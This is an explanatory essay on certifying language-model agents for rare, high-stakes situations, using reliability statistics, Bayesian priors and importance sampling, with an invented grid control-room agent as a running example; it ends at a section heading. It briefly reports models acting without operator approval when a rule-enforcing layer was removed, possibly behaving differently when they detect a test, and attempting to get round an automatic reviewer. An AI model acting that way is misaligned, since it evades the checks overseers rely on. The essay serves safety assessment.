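# Certifying Language-Model Behaviour in Rare, High-Consequence Situations

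## What would certifying a language model's behaviour mean?

Certification is a formal decision by an accountable body that the assurance offered for a stated use of a system is sufficient. Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that the system will stay within stated bounds. Aviation authorities certify airliners, and nuclear regulators judge the systems that shut reactors down. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work in settings where a single wrong action could do great harm, so the same decision comes up for them. That decision is difficult mostly because harmful actions would have to be very rare before anyone accepted the system, and very rare events are hard to observe.

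*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes certification as a judgment based on claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify the bad outcomes and how much risk of each is tolerable. Tests, analyses and reviews supply the evidence, and the argument connects that evidence to the claims. A safety case sets these out in a structured form for one system in one use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts an engineering definition that ties the case to "a given application in a given operating environment", so no safety case could cover a model in general.

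Machine-learning papers often use "certification" more narrowly. In *Lumos* (2025), it means drawing prompts at random from a chosen distribution, counting the good answers and computing an interval that should contain the true rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "safety certification" for a formal bound on the probability of harmful output. Such results are evidence, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough for a hospital or a control room, and take responsibility for that decision.

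Certifying a language model's behaviour would also require someone to decide how much risk is too much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, where risk combines how bad the harm is with how often it happens. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and leaves the tolerable level to the "current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that German roads would then count as safe despite more than 5,000 deaths a year, because Germans keep driving. The objection is fair, and it shows that people have to choose a tolerable rate of disaster before the engineering starts, because no calculation can supply one.

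### Why a failure has a probability

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each prompt therefore has a probability distribution over possible outputs. In an agent, the software turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program or sending a command, so each prompt also has a distribution over possible actions.

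A single run can hide much of that distribution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. So for most of those requests, refusal has to be described as a rate rather than a yes or no.

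Operators can try to remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, but the answers can still vary. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent one prompt a thousand times at this setting and got 80 different answers, because the load on the server changed the order in which the server added rounded numbers. After they rewrote the arithmetic, all thousand answers were identical.

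Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would have a failure probability, for the same reason ordinary software does. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a fixed program fails on the same inputs every time, but the assessor does not know which inputs those are or which inputs the program will receive.

Reliability engineers have a vocabulary for this. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly to avoid harm. The *operational profile* is the range of inputs the system meets in real use, with how often each occurs. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on one such occasion, and it combines the other three:

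probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the share of demand x in the operational profile, and p(x) is the chance that the output on x is a failure. Zhao writes down the case of a repeatable program, where p(x) is always 0 or 1, but p(x) can take any value from 0 to 1 for a sampled model.

P(x) depends on the user and p(x) on the model, and P(x) is easy to forget. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get about 87% correct answers. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would get about 59% right.

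The judge's errors can also distort the measured failure rate. If the judge misses a tenth of all failures, the measured rate is a tenth too low, which is tolerable. False alarms do more damage when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one good output in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real failure, and the measured rate will be far too high unless someone rechecks every flagged output.

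### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a model "did fine in testing" could be making any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that *nobody saw a failure*. It covers only past runs, and it needs a record of them and a judge who would have noticed a failure. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms and tested it on a digital copy of the Greek transmission network. A language model picks the analysis tools, and a separate layer of software enforces four rules, including one that blocks any action with side effects until the operator approves it. None of the 1,416 runs, which used four models, broke a rule. Taken purely as a count, that supports a compliance rate of at least about 99.8% at 95% confidence,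 a bound the paper gives. A system that broke a rule once in 500 runs on average could still have produced this record by luck.

*The model passed the test* adds a pass mark set beforehand. The value of a pass depends on the test's purpose. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours unusual and difficult cases, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use. The two can lead to very different conclusions, because repairing many faults may change very little for the user. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that repairing a hundred of those lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

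*Failures in use will be rarer than a stated rate* is a claim about the future, and here the requirements pile up. Bloomfield and Rushby want the tests chosen at random from an accurate operational profile, a test set-up that reproduces the real environment, a correct judge, enough tests, and some reason to think the future will resemble the past. The estimate also needs a confidence bound, a limit on the failure rate that a stated statistical procedure supports at a stated level. Zhao imagines a billing assistant that may fail seriously in at most 2.5% of conversations. Testing puts the rate at 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound comes out at 2.9%, so the evidence does not justify acceptance. (Nor does it prove that the assistant is over the limit.)

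Rushby adds that, besides the chance that the system fails, there is doubt about the assurance work used to estimate that chance. In "We are 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands", the once in 10,000 is the failure rate, and the 95% is how far to trust the process that led to it. Safety standards have tended to blur the two by requiring more evidence where more is at stake.

The last claim is that *failure is impossible*. Testing cannot establish this for any system with more possible inputs than anyone can try. It takes a proof that covers every state the system can reach, like those engineers use to rule out certain crashes in ordinary code, and even then people may reasonably doubt the proof or its assumptions. For a language model on its own, the claim is usually false because the standard final calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can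 come out unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens. But someone could try to prove a claim about the conventional code around the model, such as "No tool outside the approved list ever runs." The good record that Mylonas and colleagues reported came from a rule-enforcing layer of this kind. When they ran one of their models without the layer, it acted without the operator's approval in all 45 runs that called for it.

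### Rare failures and rare situations

"Rare" is an ambiguous word as well, and the ambiguity matters more than any of the terms above.

A *rare failure* is a harmful output that occurs very seldom across a large volume of ordinary use. The inputs are familiar, and an operator can read thousands of them in the logs. Rare failures still matter at scale. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

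A *rare situation* is a set of circumstances that seldom arises, however often the model fails in it. People may not know in advance what it will look like. On 28 April 2025, for example, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, this was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first there caused by overvoltage. Someone compiling test cases from earlier European blackouts would have found none with that cause.

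An invented example shows how different the two problems are. An agent works in the control room of a grid operator. It handles 1,000,000 routine requests a year, such as summarising alarms, checking maintenance plans and preparing orders to switch lines in and out. About twice a year it meets an emergency, in which lines trip, voltages swing and it has minutes to act. Such an agent is plausible, given the Greek prototype and similar work in France. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE, the French transmission operator, is connecting agents to its grid simulator for planning studies, with people supervising.

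Now suppose that this agent handles every routine request perfectly and gets every emergency wrong. It fails on 2 demands out of 1,000,002, an average failure rate of about two in a million, but it is useless exactly when the grid is in danger. Zhao warns in general terms that a low average failure probability does not establish safety. In the control room, the average is almost no evidence of how the agent handles emergencies, because nearly all the demands are routine. The two routes to disaster therefore need separate limits and separate evidence.

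### How much failure a limit allows

A simple product connects the failure rate to the harm:

expected harms per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand × chance that nothing catches the failure

The first two factors come from IEC 61508, which, as extracted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, multiplies the rate of demands by the average probability of failure on demand. The standard requires the cause of the demand to be adequately independent of the system that has to respond. A storm that trips the lines and also cuts the sensors the agent relies on would violate this requirement. The last factor is the chance that nobody catches the error in the situation where it happens. An operator who catches 99 mistakes in 100 on a quiet afternoon may catch far fewer with forty alarms sounding.

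If society tolerates one catastrophic error by the agent in 10,000 years from routine work and another from emergencies, the limit is 10⁻⁴ a year for each route, or one error in 5,000 years overall. If nothing catches a failure, the last factor is 1. Dividing 10⁻⁴ by a million routine requests a year then gives 10⁻¹⁰ per request, or one error in ten billion. Dividing it by two emergencies a year gives 5×10⁻⁵ per emergency, or one in 20,000. Rushby gives 10⁻⁴ per demand as a usual target for a nuclear reactor's primary protection system, so the agent would have to be twice as dependable as that in an emergency. If safeguards really stopped 99 errors in 100, both allowances would be a hundred times larger.

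The emergency figure is 500,000 times looser than the routine one, but it is not necessarily easier to show, because ten years of service bring only twenty emergencies, compared with ten million routine requests. Showing either figure would take a large number of tests. The emergency figure also depends on what counts as one demand. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts one complete input to an agent workflow, however many steps follow, so a whole emergency, from the first alarm to a stable grid, is a single demand. If the agent calls its model 200 times during the emergency and any call could do the damage, the allowance per call is only 2.5×10⁻⁷.

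All this assumes one operator. If 1,000 operators install the same model and each just meets its own limit, together they can expect a catastrophic error every ten years by each route. Aviation avoids this by setting its limit for the fleet, so that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the combined operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby reconstructs the well-known figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from this limit. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of these 100 types of failure is allowed a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the grid operators shared one limit this way, every allowance would shrink by a factor of 1,000.

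| Route | Demands a year per operator | Allowed failure probability, one operator | Allowed failure probability, 1,000 operators under one shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Emergencies | 2 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁸ |

Sharing a model can also cause errors in many places at once, which the table does not account for. Because grids are connected, a single disturbance can affect many control rooms at the same time, each using the same model with the same weak spots. The formula gives the same average of one catastrophic error every ten years whether errors occur in one region each decade or in ten regions on one night in a century.

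## Can testing alone show that failures are rare enough?

The simplest evidence that an agent seldom fails is a long run of tests with no failures. If the agent fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

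The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. After n tests without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, or with 99% confidence that it is below 4.6/n. At 99% confidence, a limit of one in 1,000 requires 4,602 failure-free demands, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A limit of one in a million requires 4.61 million, according to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014).

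The grid agent's limits were 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophic errors per routine request and 5×10⁻⁵ per emergency. To show at 95% confidence that it meets them, it would have to handle 3×10¹⁰ (thirty billion) routine requests and 60,000 emergencies without a catastrophic error. A single operator with a million routine requests and two emergencies a year would need 30,000 years to collect either number. The two periods are equal because each limit allows one catastrophic error in 10,000 years, and showing that at 95% confidence takes three times as long, however many requests or emergencies there are in a year.

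An agent that fails in only one emergency in 200,000, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 60,000 tests, and so of not passing. In this simple model, a plan that allows for one failure needs about 95,000 emergencies, so Bloomfield and Rushby's word for the number of tests needed once failures occur, "astronomical", is too strong here. In practice, though, engineers repair the faults they find, and because the repaired agent is a different agent, its count starts again at zero.

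### Testing faster than real time

At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their model, a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, so its chance of failing at some point in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For a ten-hour mission with a tolerated failure probability of 10⁻⁹, at ten inputs a second, p can be at most 2.78×10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running a hundred copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 11,400 years, and ten thousand copies would reduce it to 114 years. Testing would need to take even longer in practice, because an estimate from one failure is very imprecise.

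Repairing faults during testing does not shorten the required testing time enough to make it practical. Reliability-growth models predict a program's failure rate from how quickly earlier repairs reduced it. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

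Developers of language models go through a similar cycle when they search for harmful outputs and train the model not to produce them. The model improves, but each remaining failure takes longer to find. Retraining is less precise than correcting a line of code and may introduce new failures, so there is even less reason to trust the trend.

The same paper contains an exception that is easy to overlook. Butler and Finelli write the expected test time as

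test time = R · K · t / P

where R is the time one test takes, K the rate at which inputs arrive in service, t the length of the mission and P the tolerated chance of failure. K is small for a system that seldom has to act. With tests of a tenth of a second each, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years, one that receives an input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli did not make much of this. They expected slow systems to take longer over each input, they pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and flight software is not slow anyway.

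But an agent for grid emergencies is a system of this kind. Real emergencies happen twice a year, but testers can simulate one at any time. If each simulation takes ten minutes, a hundred copies of the agent can run 60,000 in just over four days. Copies also cost little, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft system. Testers can therefore run enough tests, but rare situations are still hard to certify because a simulated emergency may not be close enough to a real one, and the model may act differently when it detects a test.

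For routine requests, by contrast, the logs contain plenty of realistic examples. But running thirty billion tests at ten seconds each would take 10,000 copies of the model about a year, and a person or a program would still have to judge the answers. Sampling methods that deliberately provoke failures can reduce the number of tests needed.

Ashmore describes an even better case, in which monitoring software has to act only under particular conditions. If only a few million different inputs meet those conditions, testers can try them all. A grid emergency, with its measurements, alarms and messages from staff, has far too many variants for that, but a small conventional program that checks the agent's commands might have few enough inputs to test every one.

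### From past success to future success

The 95% in these calculations means only that a system exactly at the limit would have failed at least once in 95% of such test runs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this classical notion of confidence with the Bayesian one, in which 95% is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given the tests and what the assessor believed beforehand. An authority deciding whether to switch the agent on would rather have the Bayesian figure, but it requires stating those earlier beliefs as a prior.

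An assessor who starts with no useful belief about a system's failure rate learns little from a record without failures. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n. If all failure rates are equally plausible at the start, the chance of m more hours without failure is n/(n + m), which is a half when m equals n. To be 95% sure of the next m hours, the assessor must already have seen 19m hours without failure. So a grid agent that has handled twenty emergencies well in ten years has roughly an even chance of handling the next twenty well.

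To do better, the assessor has to use other knowledge, such as how engineers designed and checked the system. Few people can justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate, and conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require one. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They then consider every distribution that fits this statement and report the worst result after the tests.

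Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst case for the remaining 1% is that the system always fails, so the expert has to accept an overall failure probability of just over 1%. If the system then handles fifty demands without failing, that case is ruled out. The worst case is now a system that fails about once in fifty demands and passed all fifty by chance, and the overall probability drops to 0.000573, close to the original one in 2,000.

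Doubt about the safety argument can still dominate the estimated probability of failure. Strigini (2025) describes an assessor who is 90% sure that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷ but thinks it could otherwise be 10⁻². The overall probability is then about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

In the expert's example, no amount of testing brings the figure below one in 2,000, because the expert never claimed anything better. It can fall further if the expert gives some probability, P, to the system having no dangerous faults at all. The worst case then puts all the remaining doubt on a single failure rate q, chosen to do the most damage given that the system has survived n tests:

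chance of failure on the next demand ≤ the largest value over q of (1 − P) · q · (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

For the grid agent's limit of 5×10⁻⁵ per emergency, this works out as follows.

| Prior probability that the agent has no dangerous faults | Flawless emergencies needed |
|---|---|
| 93% | 540 |
| 50% | 5,600 |
| 10% | 22,000 |
| 1% | 53,000 |

The classical calculation required 60,000 tests. The claims differ slightly, because the table limits the chance of failure on the next emergency with all the assessor's doubts included, whereas the classical figure limits an unknown failure rate at 95% confidence. The prior can replace more than 99% of the tests if it is strong, but hardly any if it is weak. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since worked out worst cases of this kind for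 the chance that a system will run without failure in future.

### Starting with a few users

A prior also allows a system to be deployed on a small scale first, with its early record used to justify wider use. Reliability researchers call this bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime, but only a few copies run in the first year, so confidence about the next 10⁵ hours may be enough to begin. If conventional assurance has made the assessors 95% confident that the system has no faults, 10⁴ hours of testing without failure will support that confidence about the next 10⁵ hours. If the first year of service goes well, its record then helps justify the second year.

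In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how confident an assessor must be in a system before it operates. To be 95% confident that the system will have no accident over ten times as much operation as it has already completed safely, the assessor must start with 93% confidence that its failure probability is zero. For five times as much operation, the figure is 92%. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior belief. They also cite a calculation for a manufacturer that wants 95% confidence that its self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. This falls to 69 million if the manufacturer starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, which is a strong assumption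 about a new car.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and points out that early users run a larger risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the risk, but reply that Koopman accepts the method where justified prior confidence supports it, and that the early risk is ethically acceptable if it is tolerable from the first day and experience then lowers it. This is a good answer for an aircraft if engineers have examined its design in detail, but it fails without justified prior confidence, and early users are then taking part in an experiment.

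Evidence from past operation covers less time when adoption is faster. Suppose past operation supports confidence in five times as much future operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate that one year without failures then covers the next five years for a car fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that grows at a steady rate. Software can spread much faster than cars. If ten grid operators try the agent for a year without failures, they will meet about twenty emergencies, enough to cover the next hundred. If 1,000 operators then adopt it, they will meet those hundred in 18 days.

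### Where would confidence in a language model come from?

Assessors of conventional safety software gain prior confidence by examining the requirements, design and code until they can explain why the system should work. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and nobody understands in enough detail how the model works internally.

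Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain why this gap is serious. An expert might say that a small, simple, formally checked program may be completely correct, but that a large program is too complex to be correct and should fail very rarely. They expect experts to be more comfortable with the claim about the simple program, which is also the claim that makes prolonged testing without failures such strong evidence. That claim is usually false for a language model that samples its output, as is any other claim that failure is impossible.

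An assessor could replace "no dangerous faults" with "a failure rate too small to matter". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini do this for self-driving cars on public roads, where they don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that the probability of failure is zero. In their example, a hypothetical decision-maker uses results from simulations, test tracks, laboratory tests and similar vehicles to reach 80% confidence that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. A rate that low is small enough to ignore in a short pilot with test vehicles, but not over the life of a fleet.

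The equivalent evidence for the grid agent would be the record of earlier models, tests of its individual skills and its results in simulated emergencies. This evidence is useful, but it is hard to see how it could make anyone 50% confident, let alone 93%, that the agent fails in fewer than, say, one emergency in a million. If the simulated emergencies helped to form the prior, the assessor also cannot use them again to update it, because that would count the same evidence twice.

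Experts have found this difficult even with software they could read. In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts could not agree that the primary protection software for the Sizewell B reactor met its target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the regulators accepted 10⁻³ instead, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Extensive testing later supported the 10⁻³ figure. The grid agent's emergency limit is twenty times stricter than the one accepted for Sizewell B.

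Confident experts have also been badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. For now, someone assessing a language model would probably have to work near the bottom of the table above, where the prior barely reduces the amount of testing needed.

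### What the count takes for granted

Every figure so far assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the real operational profile, that the system does not change, and that the judge is right. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a language model.

Suppose that engineers write 600 emergency scenarios and make 100 variants of each by changing names, times and wording, for a total of 60,000 tests. If the agent's success depends only on the scenario, the variants add no information, and 600 clean results support a limit of one failure in 200. That limit is a hundred times higher than the one 60,000 independent clean results would support. Running the same prompt repeatedly has the same drawback, because it measures only the chance of failure on that prompt.

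Recent results suggest that errors cluster like this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried every question four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they got all sixteen answers right in 85.8% of families on average. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would do so in only about 61% of families. So the errors are concentrated in particular families, and retesting a model on families it already handles adds little evidence.

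The lower score is more relevant to an emergency, where a series of steps all have to be right, as in a whole family of questions rather than a single one. However, neither score is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. Selecting questions this way is good for finding weaknesses, but the result is a poor match for an operational profile.

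*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may depend on one another, and finds that more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence in the system's reliability. A very long run of successes could come from a very reliable system, but it could also come from tests so alike that one success almost guarantees the next. The effect disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system being free of faults, which an assessor can do for a simple reactor protection system but not easily for a language model.

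An operator can estimate the operational profile for routine requests by drawing a random sample from its own logs. For emergencies, the profile is much more uncertain than the limit allows. Suppose that one kind of emergency makes up one in 20,000 of the total, that the agent always fails in it, and that the test set leaves it out. Those failures alone would use up the entire allowance of 5×10⁻⁵, and 60,000 clean tests would not reveal them. At two emergencies a year, this kind would occur about once in 10,000 years, so nobody can learn from experience whether the test set is complete. Ashmore suggests testing under several plausible distributions. That helps when experts disagree about how common the known emergencies are, but it doesn't cover kinds of emergency that nobody has thought of.

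A clean record also applies only to the system that produced it, which for an agent includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the sampling settings. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors look for anything that changes over time, such as software updates, accumulating stored data and new exposure to attackers. When a developer replaces the model, the operator has to start counting again or argue that the old results still apply.

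*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for self-driving vehicles that reuse evidence from before a change when there are grounds to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence that the vehicle meets its safety target is 84.4% with no earlier evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. More old evidence adds little. The calculation also needs a starting belief, 90% in this example, that the change has not made things worse. That belief is hard to justify for a retrained language model, because the new version may be better on average but worse in the kind of emergency that matters.

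The remaining concern is the judge's false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, then 60,000 simulated emergencies will produce about 60 false alarms. An agent exactly at its limit would add about three real failures, so experts would have to review about 63 cases, which would take a few weeks at most. Over thirty billion routine requests, the same judge would produce thirty million false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person about 1,400 working years.

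Missed failures are less visible. A judge that misses one failure in ten at random raises the number of emergencies needed from 60,000 to about 67,000, a manageable increase. To show at 95% confidence that it misses no more than that, testers could plant 29 known failures and see whether it catches them all. A judge that misses the same kind of failure every time is more dangerous. If the judge is also a language model and, like the agent, wrongly treats a certain switching order as safe, it will pass that error in every test, however many are run.

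Speed is also a problem, as Butler and Finelli expected. When Ashmore's team tested a control program already in use, the program alone could run about a million cases a second on each processor core, but the rate fell to 320 with the judge included. That judge was an executable version of a formal specification, and no such specification exists for most of what a control-room agent writes.

### A statistical certificate for regulators

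Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose building this kind of testing into AI regulation. They observe that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without giving a number for acceptable risk. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the tolerated failure probability and the range of input variations the system must handle, such as glare on a camera or typing errors in a text. The developer would then have to show by statistical testing that the system stays within the limit.

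Levy and Perl test with a method called RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the model's confidence in the leading wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tail of the curve gives the probability that the model chooses a wrong answer. A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

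Testing requires an impractical number of samples when failures are very rare. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹, and write that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. They do not give the result, which at 99% confidence is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3×10¹⁸ samples. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6×10⁹, which is 500 million times fewer. For the grid agent's emergencies, using the inequality would raise the number of tests from 60,000 to 600 million. The braking example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

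Estimating the probability from the tail of a fitted curve takes far fewer samples, but it assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the observed data. Levy and Perl report that language models often break the normality assumption when the input contains typing errors, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 34 times the whole emergency allowance.

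Levy and Perl acknowledge two other limits. Random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the system fails catastrophically, and the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. The certificate could therefore be useful evidence about small variations on familiar requests, but it would not cover an unfamiliar emergency. The proposal's first stage is more promising than its second, because an authority that had to publish a tolerated failure rate before testing could apply that rate to any testing method, including a simple count of runs without failures.

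## How often does a given prompt lead to a failure too rare to observe?

Angell and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and four other small, openly available models. For all five, they could find most of the harmful answers only by sampling each request many times.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully when always taking the most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
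|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

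The judge was a small language model, and even rare mistakes could matter over this many samples. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model had refused every time. But the same judge flagged no answers for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on that model's answers is unlikely to be much above one in 50,000. So false alarms alone probably don't explain the Llama results, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals far more often.

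The *elicitation probability* is the chance that one random output for a given prompt x shows the behaviour in question, written p(x) in the formula for the probability of failure on demand. With N direct samples, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(pN), so measuring p to within 10% takes about 100/p samples. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers, that is about ten million samples.

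Finding no failures in a sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and this takes far fewer answers than measuring the rate itself, but an upper limit is not always enough. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand answers typically contained no failure, either before or after the training, so they could not show whether it had helped. It took a few hundred thousand answers to show that it had. Developers still mostly count failures directly. The paper cites the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that 0.0% of samples contained an attempt to get round an automatic reviewer.

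### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a *proposal model*, an altered version of the tested model that fails much more often, and then correcting for the alteration. The correction comes from rewriting the elicitation probability:

p = Σ m(y) · h(y) = Σ q(y) · [m(y)/q(y)] · h(y)

The sums run over all possible outputs y. The chance that the tested model writes y is m(y), and the chance that the proposal model writes it is q(y). The judge's verdict, h(y), is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over the proposal model's outputs. Testers can therefore draw N outputs from the proposal model, give each failure the weight w(y) = m(y)/q(y), and divide the total by N:

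estimate of p = (1/N) · Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ)

If the proposal model produces a failure a thousand times more often than the tested model does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the proposal model can produce every failure that the tested model can.

Suppose that in one simulated emergency the grid agent orders staff to switch out the wrong line once in 100,000 answers. An altered copy makes this mistake in half of its answers, and every version of the mistake is 50,000 times more likely than in the original. Each failure then has a weight of 1/50,000, or 2×10⁻⁵. About 50 of 100 answers from the copy are failures, so the estimated rate is 50 × 2×10⁻⁵ / 100 = 10⁻⁵, which is correct. The relative error is about 10%, the same as for ten million answers sampled directly from the original agent.

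A good proposal model needs more than a high failure rate, as a formula from Yang and colleagues shows:

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal model's outputs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different failures. In the example, r is a half and D is zero, so the right-hand side is 1/N. The ideal proposal model would fail every time and keep all the failures in their original proportions, but building it would require already knowing p.

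### Failures that the proposal model misses

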